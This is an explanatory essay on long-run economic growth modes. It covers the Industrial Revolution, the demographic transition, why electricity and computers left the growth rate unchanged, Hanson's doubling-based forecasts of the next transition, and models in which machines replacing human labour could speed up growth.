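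In the model, schooling and technical progress rise together. In England and Wales, people born in 1801–1805 averaged 2.3 years of schooling, those born in the mid-1850s 5.2, and those born around 1900 9.1. But productivity had been growing for two centuries by 1800, so mass schooling looks more like a consequence of early industrial growth than its cause, though it may have sustained growth later. The average could also hide a small group of well-educated inventors and engineers, who would have mattered more at the start.

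A related explanation gives the main role to science. Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings' *Sveriges Riksbank Prize in Economic Sciences 2025* summarises the work of the economic historian Joel Mokyr, who shared that prize. Mokyr argues that lasting growth needs a steady supply of both knowledge of why things work and instructions for making them work. For example, a brewer who understands fermentation knows which changes to a recipe are worth trying, while one with only the recipe has to improve it by trial and error. On this view, inventions before the Industrial Revolution should have brought one-off gains that soon ran out, while later ones should have led to further inventions.

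The growth of scientific journals fits this view. From around 1750, the number of journals doubled every 15 years, twice as fast as in the century before. By 1900 there were about a thousand times as many journals as in 1750, and the world economy had begun to grow at a similar rate. *Growth Rates of Modern Science* puts the long-run growth of publications at 4.1% a year, a doubling time of 17 years, and finds that the British economy grew slightly more slowly.

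The similar growth rates of science and the economy do not show which caused the other, since richer countries can also afford more scientists. Science is a tiny part of output, so it can't have come to determine the economy's growth rate by becoming most of the economy, as farming did. If science did determine that rate, it did so by making every other sector more productive.

### How much was chance?

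Economists have not settled on one of these explanations. Conversable Economist's *A Nobel for the Economics of Technology* (2025) says Mokyr and the other two winners fully deserved the prize, but disputes the prize committee's statement that they had explained innovation-driven growth.

Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Combinatorial Model of World Economic History*, argue that the Industrial Revolution needs no special cause. People have always tinkered with the goods they had and sometimes combined them into something new, as when gliders and petrol engines became aeroplanes. If M is the number of different goods, the number of new ones in each period is

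P·(α₁·C(M,1) + α₂·C(M,2) + α₃·C(M,3) + α₄·C(M,4))

where C(M,i) is the number of ways to choose i goods out of M, and P and the α's set the small chance that a choice leads to something useful. With 10 goods, there are 385 ways to choose up to four of them. With 100 goods, there are about 4.1 million. A tenfold rise in the number of goods therefore gives tinkerers more than 10,000 times as many possibilities.

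In this model, the number of goods barely grows for a very long time and then explodes. Rulers who seize inventions lower P, which can delay the explosion but not prevent it. Koppl and colleagues conclude that a takeoff was certain to come eventually, but that its arrival in England around 1800 was largely accidental.

The model is a useful warning that a sudden change in the data doesn't prove something special happened just before it, but it doesn't fully explain growth. The researchers chose its parameters to fit world output since AD 1, and they took population from historical estimates instead of explaining it. Nothing in the formula makes the explosive growth level off, although world growth has stopped accelerating. The model also describes a single accelerating process, without separate modes.

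Chance can play a larger part in other theories. Roodman mentions a model by Becker, Murphy and Tamura in which the same economy can settle at either a low or a high income, depending partly on luck, so no economy was bound to take off. Historians have only one Industrial Revolution to study, so they can't test whether it would happen again if history were rerun.

Some of these explanations fit together. English productivity began to grow around 1600, perhaps because of printing, literacy and trade. Coal then removed the limit that land had put on growth, and science and schooling helped keep it going. The evidence on timing supports this sequence better than any single-cause theory, but it doesn't explain why this happened first in England.

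### How the demographic transition broke the link from output to people

The demographic transition is the change from many births and many early deaths to few of both. Death rates fall first, and birth rates follow, often several decades later. The population grows quickly in between.

Industrial growth at first mainly increased population, as earlier improvements in farming had. In Western Europe, population growth accounted for two-thirds of output growth between 1500 and 1820. Better food helped more children survive, and higher incomes allowed people to marry more readily. But output was now growing too fast for population growth to match it. Population growth's share of output growth fell to 40% between 1820 and 1870, and to 20% between 1929 and 1990, according to Galor and Weil.

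Fertility peaked in England and Wales in 1871 and in Germany in 1875. Over the next 30 years, yearly births in England fell from 154 to 109 per 1,000 women aged 15 to 44. Galor and Weil attribute the reversal to faster technical progress, which also drives the rest of their model. It makes families richer, so they can afford more children, but it also makes each child's education more worthwhile. The first effect is stronger early on, but the second later outweighs it, and parents have fewer children and spend more on each.

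*Education rather than age structure brings demographic dividend* cites direct evidence for this trade-off from studies of Prussia and Ireland, which found that education and falling fertility reinforced each other. *Two universal pathways in demographic transition* (Itao, 2026) looked for a common pattern in 237 countries and territories between 1800 and 2020. It found that until about 1950, the birth rate multiplied by life expectancy stayed roughly constant in countries where births were falling. Since then, the birth rate has fallen much more for a given rise in life expectancy. A rise from 60 to 77 years goes with a 63% drop in the birth rate on the new pattern, compared with 22% on the old one.

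Itao reproduces the two patterns with a model in which parents choose how many children to have and how long to educate them. The old pattern appears when parents don't pay for education, and the new one appears when they do. This supports Galor and Weil's mechanism, but Itao finds that changing customs and rising social mobility can also speed up the shift.

Prosperity no longer led to more people, which broke Kremer's feedback loop. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, dates the break to about 1880 and argues that it explains why growth in the leading economies then stopped accelerating. Capital and technology still increased with output, but without a matching increase in people, they were not enough to accelerate growth. Output per person in those economies has grown by about 2% a year since 1900, while a growing number of researchers has made up for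 the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas.

The 1880 date applies only to the countries that industrialised first. World population growth did not start to slow until about 1970, which may partly explain why world output kept accelerating until the middle of the twentieth century.

The demographic transition therefore offers a reason why growth would be roughly constant in the industrial mode. Under farming, however, the feedback loop was still intact, so growth should have sped up within the mode. If it really was steady for thousands of years, something else must have kept it from speeding up, such as new ideas becoming harder to find or repeated plagues and famines.

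## Why did electricity and computers not start a new mode?

Neither electricity nor computers permanently raised the economy's growth rate, even though both reached almost every workplace in the industrial world and economists count them among the most important sources of modern growth.

### What a general-purpose technology does

Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg set out the idea of a general-purpose technology in a 1995 paper. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) summarises their idea as a technology that spreads through most of the economy, keeps improving, and leads its users to make further inventions.

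Those further inventions matter most. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg argued that progress in the core technology makes research more productive in the industries that use it. For example, electric motors saved factories some energy, but they also let engineers design better factories.

An ordinary invention raises productivity growth only while people are adopting it. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) give the example of the light bulb. Once everyone had light bulbs, output per hour stayed higher, but its growth returned to the old rate. A general-purpose technology delays that return because people keep finding new uses for it.

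General purpose technology is a loose category. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, worried that lists of these technologies, which ran from the waterwheel to lasers, had become too long. There may not have been that many separate revolutions.

### Why the gains come late

American factories began using electricity in the nineteenth century, but total factor productivity (TFP) in manufacturing grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades before 1919. It grew by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929.

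David and Wright attribute much of the delay to old buildings. In a steam-powered factory, long overhead shafts and belts carried power to the machines. Owners often added an electric motor to turn a section of shafting, because scrapping a usable plant didn't pay. In the 1920s, when power was cheaper and investment was booming, firms built new plants in which each machine had its own motor. Without the shafts, a factory could be a light, single-storey building with its machines arranged in the order of the work, and one department could be changed without stopping all the others.

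Electricity was not the only cause. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and industrial wages were 50 to 70% higher relative to prices than a decade earlier, which gave employers a strong reason to organise work better.

The surge was also much weaker outside manufacturing. Over the decade, which was probably electricity's best, TFP rose 76% in manufacturing but only 14% in farming. It rose 22% in the private economy as a whole, or just 2% a year.

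Steam took even longer to affect growth. *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2004) estimates that it contributed little to British growth before 1830. According to *A New Industrial Revolution?* (Kishtainy, 2025), the sectors that used steam were at first too small to affect total growth, and computers have contributed to growth sooner than steam did.

Part of the delay is a measurement problem. Economists calculate total factor productivity (TFP) growth by subtracting the contributions of capital and labour from output growth. If the accounts omit an output or an input, the TFP estimate will be wrong.

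Suppose a firm has 100 workers who make 100 units a year. For one year, ten of them redesign the work and train the others, and the firm makes 90 units. Measured productivity falls by 10% because the statistics don't count the new methods as output. The next year the ten return to production and the firm makes 115 units. Measured productivity rises by 28%, which overstates the improvement, since some of the extra output is a return on the uncounted investment.

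Brynjolfsson and colleagues call this pattern the productivity J-curve, because measured productivity first dips below its true path and later rises. The measurement error disappears in the long run, once firms invest in such assets at a steady rate.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues used stock prices to estimate the missing investment. If investors value a firm at more than its equipment and buildings would cost to replace, the difference may reflect know-how and organisation that the accounts leave out. This adjustment put American TFP 11.3% above the official figure at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017, so it added only about 0.3 percentage points a year to TFP growth over that period. Even that may be an overestimate, because stock prices also reflect monopoly profits and optimism.

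The J-curve can't explain why electricity has not produced a new growth mode after more than a century, because it explains only why a new technology seems disappointing for a few decades.

### Steady growth through a run of great inventions

American income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years (Jones 2026, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*), a roughly 20-fold rise. Electricity, engines, semiconductors and the internet all arrived during that period, but none of them raised the long-run growth rate.

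Hanson similarly observes in IEEE Spectrum that no short-term acceleration in world economic growth between 1950 and 2003 could be traced to a particular technology. He argues that systems with more parts improve more smoothly, and that the world economy has more parts than anything else people have made. The way technologies spread may also hide their effects. In the model in *Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies* (Helpman and Trajtenberg, 1996), each industry that adopts a general purpose technology sets off its own two-phase cycle, and sustained growth comes only at the end.

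Jones notes that a desktop computer now has about 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but information technology has made up only about 3 to 4.5% of American value added since 1985. Its share stayed small because the price of computing fell almost as fast as its quantity rose. Cheap computing also helps with only some of the tasks that production requires, and the rest act as weak links that limit total output.

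### Did these technologies leave growth unchanged or keep it from falling?

The simplest reading of this record is that general-purpose technologies don't affect the long-run growth rate. Jones also suggests a more pessimistic reading, in which growth would have slowed without these technologies because new ideas were getting harder to find.

At 2% a year, income rises 1.8-fold in 30 years. If electricity could raise income by only that much, the economy needed another invention of similar power a generation later to keep growing at the same rate. On the first reading, growth would have continued at 2% either way.

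Some evidence supports the pessimistic reading. It has taken a growing number of researchers to keep productivity growing at a steady rate. American output per hour grew 2.3% a year from 1947 to 2007 but has grown only 1.6% a year since, according to *Will AI Be the Next Growth Engine?* (2025) by ITIF, an American think tank. ITIF explains the slowdown with a theory of long waves, in which a general-purpose technology brings 20 to 30 years of strong growth once it is cheap and good enough, and then runs out of new uses.

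A weakness of this reading is that it requires replacements to have arrived at about the right time for 150 years. This is less of a coincidence if the technologies overlapped and a growing research effort produced them fairly regularly. The additive model of productivity is a compromise in which electricity and the internal combustion engine sped up growth around 1930, but their effect on the percentage rate then faded.

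The pessimistic reading seems more plausible, but nobody can observe an American economy without electricity. If the pessimistic reading is right, steam, electricity and computers were successive parts of the industrial mode, and growth at the industrial rate depended on a series of such technologies.

### Hanson's argument about human time

Hanson's explanation of what could start a new mode begins with diminishing returns. If you keep improving one part of a system by equal steps, the whole gains less each time. Someone who uses a computer mainly for word processing barely notices when its speed doubles again.

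The same applies to sectors of the economy. In rich countries, farming, mining, energy, communications, transport and construction each account for only a small percentage of activity. Hanson thinks even radical nanotechnology, which might build goods atom by atom, would not be enough to start a new growth mode. It would mainly make capital cheaper for manufacturing, which is under 10% of American output.

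Human time and attention are different because every sector needs them. About two thirds of income in rich countries goes directly to wages, and Hanson argues that much of the rest pays for labour indirectly, since profits often reward the earlier work of entrepreneurs. Jones puts capital's share at 37%, which leaves a similar 63% for labour. Hanson concludes that the next jump is most likely to come from something that replaces human labour or greatly improves it.

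If an input that accounts for a share s of all spending became free, and people kept buying everything in the same proportions, output could rise by a factor of 1/(1 − s). The last column shows this gain spread over 20 years.

| What becomes free | Share of spending | Output rises by | Extra growth per year for 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | 10% | 11% | 0.5% |
| All capital | 37% | 59% | 2.3% |
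| All labour | 67% | 200% | 5.6% |

Free labour would bring the largest gain, but even that gives only a threefold rise in this calculation, after which growth returns to its old rate. A large share of income is therefore not enough to produce a new mode. The scarce input also has to start growing faster and keep doing so, which is why Hanson's case depends on machine workers that factories could produce much faster than people can raise and train children.

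In an earlier essay, *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, Hanson (1998) reached a related conclusion from investment theory. Investors fund the most profitable projects first, so the return on the least profitable project they expect to fund shows how attractive further investment is. Hanson argued that a technology would have to raise that return greatly to switch the economy to fast growth, so it would have to be useful almost everywhere.

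### Would the argument have predicted farming and industry?

Neither earlier transition removed the need for human labour. Farming was hard work, and factories employed men, women and children for long hours.

In those economies, though, labour was not the scarcest input. Well-fed foragers multiplied quickly, so more food soon meant more workers. Their numbers were limited by the food they could get from the land, and farming raised that limit. For the transition to industry, estimates by Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson imply that in a competitive market before 1760, land would have earned about 54% of English income and labour 46%. An economist who applied Hanson's reasoning in 1750 would have looked for something that relieved the shortage of land, as coal did.

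The general argument, that a new mode must relieve the shortage of whatever input limits the economy, fits both transitions fairly well. The specific claim about labour applies only after the demographic transition, when more output no longer led to more people. This extension is reasonable, but we chose the limiting input with hindsight.

Industry replaced people in particular tasks. When machines took over spinning in the eighteenth century, cheap yarn increased demand for weavers and their wages rose, but power looms later ruined their trade. New work appeared for engineers, machine technicians and telephone operators, however, and Kishtainy notes that labour's share of income was still relatively stable when the economist Nicholas Kaldor described it in the 1960s. People remained essential to production even though the growth rate had increased roughly 60-fold.

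Hanson's argument for ruling out small sectors is weaker. Farming and industry both started as tiny parts of the economy, and the same reasoning would have ruled out coal mining in 1600. The test should be how large a sector can become, and its present share is a poor guide to that.

A better method of research is another possible exception, because it takes up very little of the economy but could speed up progress everywhere. Crafts (2021), in *Artificial intelligence as a general-purpose technology*, argues that the essence of the Industrial Revolution was "the 'invention of a new method of invention'" rather than rapid productivity growth in the short run. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, also expect such inventions to have long-lasting effects on growth. But computers transformed research in many fields without raising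 the growth rate, so better research methods can't be sufficient either.

### Can anyone recognise a new mode in advance?

Several researchers use different names for the two kinds of technology. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, list five waves of technology since 1770, each with its own general-purpose technologies, and reserve the term "production revolution" for the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Garfinkel (2023), in *The impact of artificial intelligence*, distinguishes general-purpose from revolutionary technologies and argues that AI would probably be revolutionary if it replaced human labour in most domains. The first distinction is little help to forecasters because it relies on what happened afterwards. Garfinkel's condition is more useful because it describes what the technology would have to do.

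The record suggests a similar but more general test. A technology sustains the existing mode if it makes production more efficient but leaves growth dependent on the same slow-growing input. It can start a new mode if it lets that input, or a substitute, grow much faster for a long time. Electricity and computers made workers more productive but did not make the supply of workers grow faster.

Passing this test would not guarantee a new mode, because another input could then limit growth. A technology that fails it might still be necessary for a later transition. In *What Will Be Fifth Meta-Innovation?*, Hanson (2022) suggests that language, writing and electronic computing plausibly helped make later changes possible.

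Economic data could give some warning of a new growth mode. William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, modelled an economy in which information capital gradually replaces labour, and derived signs that should appear as growth accelerates. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, five of seven tests on American data up to about 2014 were negative, including those for faster growth in productivity and wages. Capital's share of income was rising, but at the rate since 2000 it would take until about 2100 to reach 80%, the level at which growth in the model passes 20% a year. In the blog post *Failed Singularity Model*, Hanson called this a good standard for future models.

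The shares in these tests are likely to change before the growth rate does. Coal's share of English energy use, for example, rose long before total output grew rapidly. By contrast, computers and related equipment fell from 0.7% to 0.5% of American private capital between 1990 and 2012, while software rose from 0.7% to 1.6%. A rising share may still not lead to faster overall growth, since most fast-growing sectors level off.

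## When would the next transition come if the past pattern held, and how fast would growth be?

Hanson estimates the date of the next transition from the pattern of earlier ones, without assuming what will cause it. He measures how much output grew within each earlier mode and how much growth sped up at each transition, then assumes that the next values come from the same distributions. Each past mode gives one estimate of when the industrial mode might end, and these estimates range from 1963 to 2162.

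### Counting doublings

Because the modes grew at such different speeds, Hanson compares their lengths in doublings of the economy rather than in years. By the count in IEEE Spectrum, the economy doubled nine times under foraging, seven times under farming and ten times under industry up to 2008. If industry lasted only as many doublings as either earlier mode, it would already have ended, and Hanson wrote that a transition seemed overdue. The growth of animal brains, which he treats as a still earlier mode, went through 16 doublings. If industry matched that, it would have six doublings left after 2008, and Hanson estimated that the sixth would end around 2075.

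The May 2000 paper applies the same reasoning to both of its fitted models.

| Model | What stays similar from mode to mode | Dates from earlier economic modes | Date from brain growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of four exponentials | Rise in world output | 1963, 2032, 2066 | 2162 |
| CES | Rise in world output | 1976, 1996 | 2072 |
| CES | Doublings of the leading mode while it dominates | 2067, 2075 | 2120 |

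The 1963 date comes from the unnamed mode that doubled every 58 years. For the last row, Hanson starts counting in 2020, when industry becomes dominant in the CES model, and assumes it doubles every 6.3 years from then on. The next transition would then come in about 2067 if industry lasts for 7.6 doublings, as farming did, or about 2075 if it lasts for 8.9, as foraging did. World output has never doubled in 6.3 years, so these dates depend on an acceleration that has not begun.

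Three of the dates have passed without a transition. This does not refute the method. If the three modes are random draws from one distribution, each is equally likely to be the longest, so industry had a one-in-three chance of outlasting both foraging and farming. But the missed dates remove most of the method's precision. In the first CES version, foraging and farming can no longer be used to estimate a date, which leaves only brain growth, the case least like an economy.

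A growth mode that has lasted a long time is not necessarily "overdue" to end. Nobody knows whether a mode becomes more likely to end as it ages, like a light bulb wearing out, or whether its chance of ending stays the same, like a radioactive atom's chance of decaying.

The number of doublings in each mode depends on when that mode is taken to start. In De Long's series, counting back ten doublings from 2008 leads to about 1500, long before most people would date the start of industry. Starting in 1800 leaves between eight and nine, and dropping De Long's allowance for new goods removes another two. On that count, industry had been through fewer doublings than farming by 2008, so the next transition was not overdue. Farming's count is just as uncertain. If 40 million people were alive around 5000 BC, as Blaxter estimated, farming had fewer than four doublings instead of seven.

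### What present growth does to the date

Six doublings in the 67 years from 2008 to 2075 would mean one about every 11 years. The CES model produces almost exactly that rate because its industrial growth keeps accelerating through the century. At the 15-year doubling time that the 2008 article itself uses, six doublings would take 90 years and end in 2098.

Actual growth has been slower still. Hanson's *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?* gives an average doubling time of 24 years since 1980. The next table carries that rate forward from 2008, along with the International Monetary Fund's forecasts for 2026 (3.1%) and 2027 (3.4%).

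| Growth after 2008 | Doubling time | Sixteenth doubling ends |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating, as in the CES model | 11 years on average | 2075 |
| Constant, as in the 2008 article | 15 years | 2098 |
| 3.1% a year plus 0.7 points for new goods | 18.6 years | 2120 |
| 3.4% a year | 20.7 years | 2132 |
| 3.1% a year | 22.7 years | 2144 |
| Average since 1980 | 24 years | 2152 |

The third row is arguably the fairest, since the ten doublings already include De Long's allowance for new goods. A single year is a weak basis for a century-long projection, and 2026 has had a war in the Middle East and oil above $100 a barrel, according to Khaleej Times' *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (2026). Still, no recent growth rate gives a date close to 2075. To reach the transition by then, the economy would have to double about twice as fast as it does now, before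 any new mode appears, though the date is often cited as if it followed from counting doublings alone.

The same problem affects the dates 2067 and 2075 in the last row of the first table. If each doubling after 2020 took 21 to 23 years, they would move to the late twenty-second or early twenty-third century. An industrial mode that slow would also have become dominant before 2020, which makes these later dates somewhat earlier. Roodman's date of 2047, which comes from a different method, has moved later for the same reason.

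### How fast the next mode would be

Hanson estimates the speed of growth in the same way, by dividing the present doubling time by past speed-ups. In the 2008 article, the result is a new doubling time of a week to a month, but it depends on which present doubling time he starts from.

| Doubling time before the transition | After a 60-fold speed-up | After a 250-fold speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 6.3 years (industry's final rate in the CES model) | 5 weeks | 9 days |
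| 15 years | 3 months | 3 weeks |
| 22.7 years (growth of 3.1%) | 4½ months | 1 month |

Only the first row fits the article's range, but the 60-fold figure comes from dividing farming's 900 years by 15, so the article seems to mix two estimates of industrial growth. At today's slower pace, a consistent range would be one to four and a half months.

In the May 2000 paper, the CES model gives doubling times of 1.3, 2.1 and 2.3 weeks, which Hanson calls a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate. The three figures are close because the three speed-ups in that model, including the one from brains to foragers, are all between about 145 and 250. The sum of exponentials gives sample doubling times of roughly 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 4 years, the longest about 80 times the shortest. Output that doubled every four years would grow 19% a year, which is extraordinary by historical standards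 but far slower than doubling every two weeks.

A mode this fast would not last long if, like earlier modes, it had 9 to 16 doublings. In *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, Hanson supposes that output doubles every month and concludes that the mode would last only a year or so before something else changed. Even with a two-year doubling time and 20 doublings, more than any earlier mode had, it would last only 40 years.

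### From first notice to full speed

Hanson illustrates the transition with a new mode that doubles every 2.3 weeks and takes over as gradually, relative to its own speed, as industry did. He arbitrarily picks 2041 as the year it becomes noticeable, when the growth rate is 6% higher than before (for example, 3.3% a year instead of 3.1%). The year before, the increase is below 0.4%. By 2047, the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

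The 2008 article describes a similar path, in which output starts doubling every year within three years of a noticeable departure from normal fluctuations, and two years after that it might have grown a million-fold.

In the CES model, a transition lasts 4.4/(a × the difference in growth rates) years. With industry's power (a = 0.094) and a doubling time of 2.3 weeks, it would take about three years. If the new mode replaced industry as sharply as farming replaced foraging (a = 2.4), it would take about six weeks. With industry's power and a three-month doubling time, it would take 17 years, giving the economy far more time to adjust.

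Hanson also notes that each past transition took much less time than one doubling in the mode before. If the next one followed this pattern, it would take well under 15 or 20 years. This rule is looser than the formula and probably safer, since it doesn't rely on a fitted power that is hard to interpret.

The first sign of a transition, a 6% relative rise in the growth rate, would be easy to miss because ordinary fluctuations can be larger. World growth was 3.5% in 2025 and is forecast to be 3.1% in 2026, a relative fall of 11% with no new mode involved. Economists watching only total output would probably not recognise the rise until a year or two later, when much of the slow part of the transition would already be over.

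### How much two or three cases can tell us

The method assumes that the economy doubles a similar number of times in each mode. The 2008 article says only that the numbers might be similar "for some as yet unknown reason". The threshold and discovery theories explain why a transition should depend on the size of the economy, but neither implies that the economy should grow by the same factor in each mode.

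The small sample makes this worse. If the CES model's estimates for foraging and farming, 8.9 and 7.6 doublings, are exactly right, and the logarithm of the number of doublings follows a bell curve, a standard 95% prediction interval for the next mode runs from about 1.5 to 47 doublings. Adding brain growth's 16 doublings raises the upper end to 72, because 16 is so far from the other two values. At 22 years per doubling, the upper end is many centuries away.

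Including brain growth has the opposite effect on the estimated size of the speed-up. The two economic transitions alone give an interval from no speed-up to a tens of thousands-fold one. Adding the step from brains to foragers narrows it to between 40-fold and 760-fold. Hanson's precise-looking forecast of speed therefore depends heavily on treating the brain size of prehistoric animals as an earlier stage of economic growth. Even these intervals are too narrow, because they don't account for errors in the population data or Hanson's freedom to choose the number of modes after seeing the record.

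We can also test the method on the last transition by imagining a forecaster in the farming era who knows Hanson's fitted figures for foraging and farming. Foraging lasted 8.9 doublings. If farming lasted as many, at 909 years each, the next mode would begin around AD 3230. In the CES model, industry becomes dominant in 2020, about 1,200 years earlier. If growth again sped up 250-fold, the doubling time would fall from 909 years to 3.6. Industry's observed doubling time is 15 to 24 years, and the CES model puts it at 6.3.

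Those errors are large, but a forecaster who expected 900-year doublings to continue would have done much worse on speed. This is the best argument for taking the pattern seriously despite the tiny sample. Hanson similarly observes that such forecasts would have seemed just as fantastic before the earlier transitions. The method would not have helped anyone alive in 1700 predict the timing.

### A chance of acceleration in every doubling

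Christiano's rule, from his exchange with Garfinkel, is that growth sometimes speeds up, and that the time until it next does so is roughly proportional to the current doubling time. A forecaster should therefore allow some chance of a significant acceleration during each doubling of output. The rule doesn't assume distinct modes or a fixed number of doublings between transitions, and it never implies that a transition is overdue.

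If each doubling of output has a probability p of bringing an acceleration, the chance of at least one acceleration in n doublings is 1 − (1 − p)^n. At 3.1% annual growth, output doubles about 3.3 times between the end of 2026 and 2100, and about 7.7 times by 2200.

| Chance per doubling | Chance by 2100 | Chance by 2200 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15% | 33% |
| 7% | 21% | 43% |
| 10% | 29% | 55% |
| 20% | 52% | 82% |

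Christiano did not give a value for p. One way to estimate it is from Hanson's modes. Foraging, farming and industry together have had about 27 doublings and two transitions, which implies a 7% chance of a transition per doubling and a 21% chance of one by 2100. Someone who also counts smaller accelerations would choose a higher value, but would then be forecasting something less dramatic than a new growth mode.

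Christiano added that after decades of slowing growth, stagnation should now seem more likely than the base rate suggests. So 21% may be too high as a purely historical estimate, but it is far from negligible and is a more defensible summary of the record than any of Hanson's dates.

### What a shrinking population would do to the date

All of these projections assume that output keeps doubling, which is no longer a safe assumption. Pethokoukis (2026), in *Is progress possible in an empty world?*, cites a paper by the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick, who think people are probably already having too few children to keep the population constant in the long run. As far as they can tell, this has never happened before, even during wars or pandemics. The population is still growing because the generations now of childbearing age are large.

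Growth models have typically assumed a rising or constant population rather than a shrinking one, as Charles Jones explains in an article from Stanford Graduate School of Business. In *Shrinking Economies Don’t Innovate*, Hanson describes a simple model by Jones in which output is Y = A^a·N, where A is technology and N is population, and A improves at a rate proportional to N^b·A^c. If N shrinks exponentially, the growth rate of A falls towards zero. Income per person then levels off, and total output falls with the population.

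Hanson estimates how much innovation would still happen before such a pause. He assumes that innovation is proportional to the size of the economy, and that the economy grows at its usual rate for another 30 years and then shrinks forever. An economy of size Y that doubles every D years produces Y·D·(2^(T/D) − 1)/ln 2 in T years. One that halves every H years produces Y·H/ln 2 over its entire future. Setting the two equal gives

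T = D·log₂(1 + H/D)

This is how many years of normal growth would produce as much innovation as the whole decline. With D at 23.9 years, the 30 years before the peak and the decline after it add up as follows.

| Children per woman | Population halves every | Innovation left, in years of normal growth | The same, in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 30 years | 58 | 2.4 |
| 1.48 | 60 years | 73 | 3.1 |
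| 1.68 | 120 years | 92 | 3.8 |

Industry had been through 10 to 11 doublings when Hanson made this estimate. Another 2.4 to 3.8 would bring the total to at most 14.5, so the sixteenth doubling, which the 2008 article expected around 2075, would not happen until the population recovered. If a new mode requires the economy to reach a certain size, the prospects for a transition are worse, because output itself would double only about 1.3 times before its peak.

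On the rule of 7% per doubling, about three more doublings' worth of activity gives a 20% chance of a transition before the pause. Steady growth gives almost the same chance by 2100, but that chance then rises to 43% by 2200, while the pause keeps it at about 20%.

Hanson's assumption about the peak is pessimistic. The United Nations expects population to peak in 2084, about 30 years later than he does, and using that date adds 1.3 doublings to each row. Even in the most favourable case, the total then falls just short of 16. Output could also keep growing after population peaks. A population that halves every 60 years shrinks by about 1.2% a year, and if output per person kept growing at the last century's rate of 2% a year, it would more than offset that decline at first. The share of people working in research could also rise, though not forever. These factors would delay the pause by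 decades but wouldn't prevent it if fertility stays low.

Hanson has changed his forecast because of this. In *Turn the Ship, or Abandon It*, he writes that he used to expect rapid growth by default and now expects several centuries of economic decline, with a pause in innovation, starting in about 40 years. Population would eventually recover through insular groups with many children, such as the Amish, who have little interest in new technology. In *Robin Hanson*, an Info-Tech Research Group interview given ten years after his book about a future economy of emulated human minds, he fears that this future "will be put off for longer than I had hoped", though he still expects it to come eventually.

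The change also reflects how late Hanson expected the necessary technology to arrive. In *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, he gave a median date of about 2150 for human-level AI, long after his projected decline begins. He made that estimate in the days of GPT-3, and it looks very late now. An earlier arrival would change the forecast, because he also thinks cheap human-level AI could replace the missing people and keep the economy growing if it came before the decline went too far.

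## Could machines that replace human labour start a new mode?

Machines that could do all human work might speed up growth in two ways. They could build more machines, so the workforce would grow as fast as factories could make them. They could also do research, which would restart the ideas feedback loop that falling fertility broke. Economists model automated production and automated research separately because they need different assumptions and can lead to different kinds of growth.

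### Machines that build machines

The simplest model of automated production has a single input, K, the stock of machines, buildings and equipment. Output is

Y = A·K

where A is how much a unit of capital produces in a year. If people reinvest a share s of output, and a share δ of the capital wears out each year, the stock grows by sA·K − δK a year. Its growth rate is therefore sA − δ, and output grows at the same rate. Nothing in the formula slows growth down as K increases.

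The same arithmetic partly describes today's economy. The world's capital is worth roughly three times yearly output, so A is about 0.33. If people invest a quarter of output and 5% of capital wears out each year, growth is 3.3%. But investing more would not raise growth for long, because there would be too few workers to use the extra machines. If capital earns 37% of income, as Jones estimates for the United States, doubling the capital with the same workforce raises output by only 29%. A then falls to about 0.21, and investing a quarter of output does little more than replace what wears out.

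Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, says this is why people now consume about four-fifths of what they produce and use most of the rest to replace old capital. If machines did the work, A would stay the same however many machines there were, and people could reinvest far more. The table uses rough figures, with δ at 5% and growth compounding continuously.

| Economy | Share reinvested (s) | Output per unit of capital (A) | Growth per year (sA − δ) | Doubling time |
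|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roughly today's | 25% | 0.33 | 3% | 21 years |
| Automated, with today's mix of capital | 80% | 0.33 | 22% | 3 years |
| Automated, mostly heavy industry | 80% | 0.75 | 55% | 15 months |
| Automated, mostly heavy industry | 100% | 0.75 | 70% | 1 year |

A is higher in the last two rows because houses, shops and offices tie up a lot of capital without producing machines.

The review *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023, revised 2025) interprets A as the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. Output grows at a steady rate if A stays fixed, and the growth rate rises as better technology raises A.

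Land and raw materials would probably limit how much growth could speed up if machines replaced human labour. Trammell and Korinek consider an economy in which natural resources earn a fixed share of income and machines can replace everything else. Output then grows at the rate of technical progress divided by the resource share, which is now under 5%. At a 5% share, growth is 20 times the rate of technical progress, compared with 1.5 times when capital earns a third of income and labour earns the rest. Full automation would therefore raise growth about 13-fold, from roughly 2% to 26% a year if technology improves by 1.3% a year. A 60-fold rise would require a resource share of only about 1%.

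Robots could replace human labour even if they never got cheaper. A firm can spend money on better equipment for its workers or on robots that do the same work. In one of the models that Trammell and Korinek describe, robots become the better choice once equipment per worker exceeds the price of a robot times α/(1 − α), where α is capital's share of income. If α is one third, a $300,000 robot that does one person's job is worth building once each worker has $150,000 of equipment. As wages and investment rose, firms would eventually reach that point, much as factories eventually became profitable in Hansen and Prescott's model. The argument assumes that someone can build such a robot at some price. It also assumes that equipment per worker keeps increasing, which a long pause in innovation could prevent.

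### When wealth limits investment instead of patience

The growth rate sA − δ also depends on how much people are willing to reinvest. In the 1998 essay on investment, Hanson distinguished a slow situation from a fast one. In the slow one, patience limits investment because people prefer a dollar now to a dollar next year and invest only if the return makes up for the wait. When technology creates more good projects, they mostly invest more at nearly the same return. In the fast one, people already invest almost everything they can. With little wealth left to invest, better technology raises the return, and growth can become very rapid.

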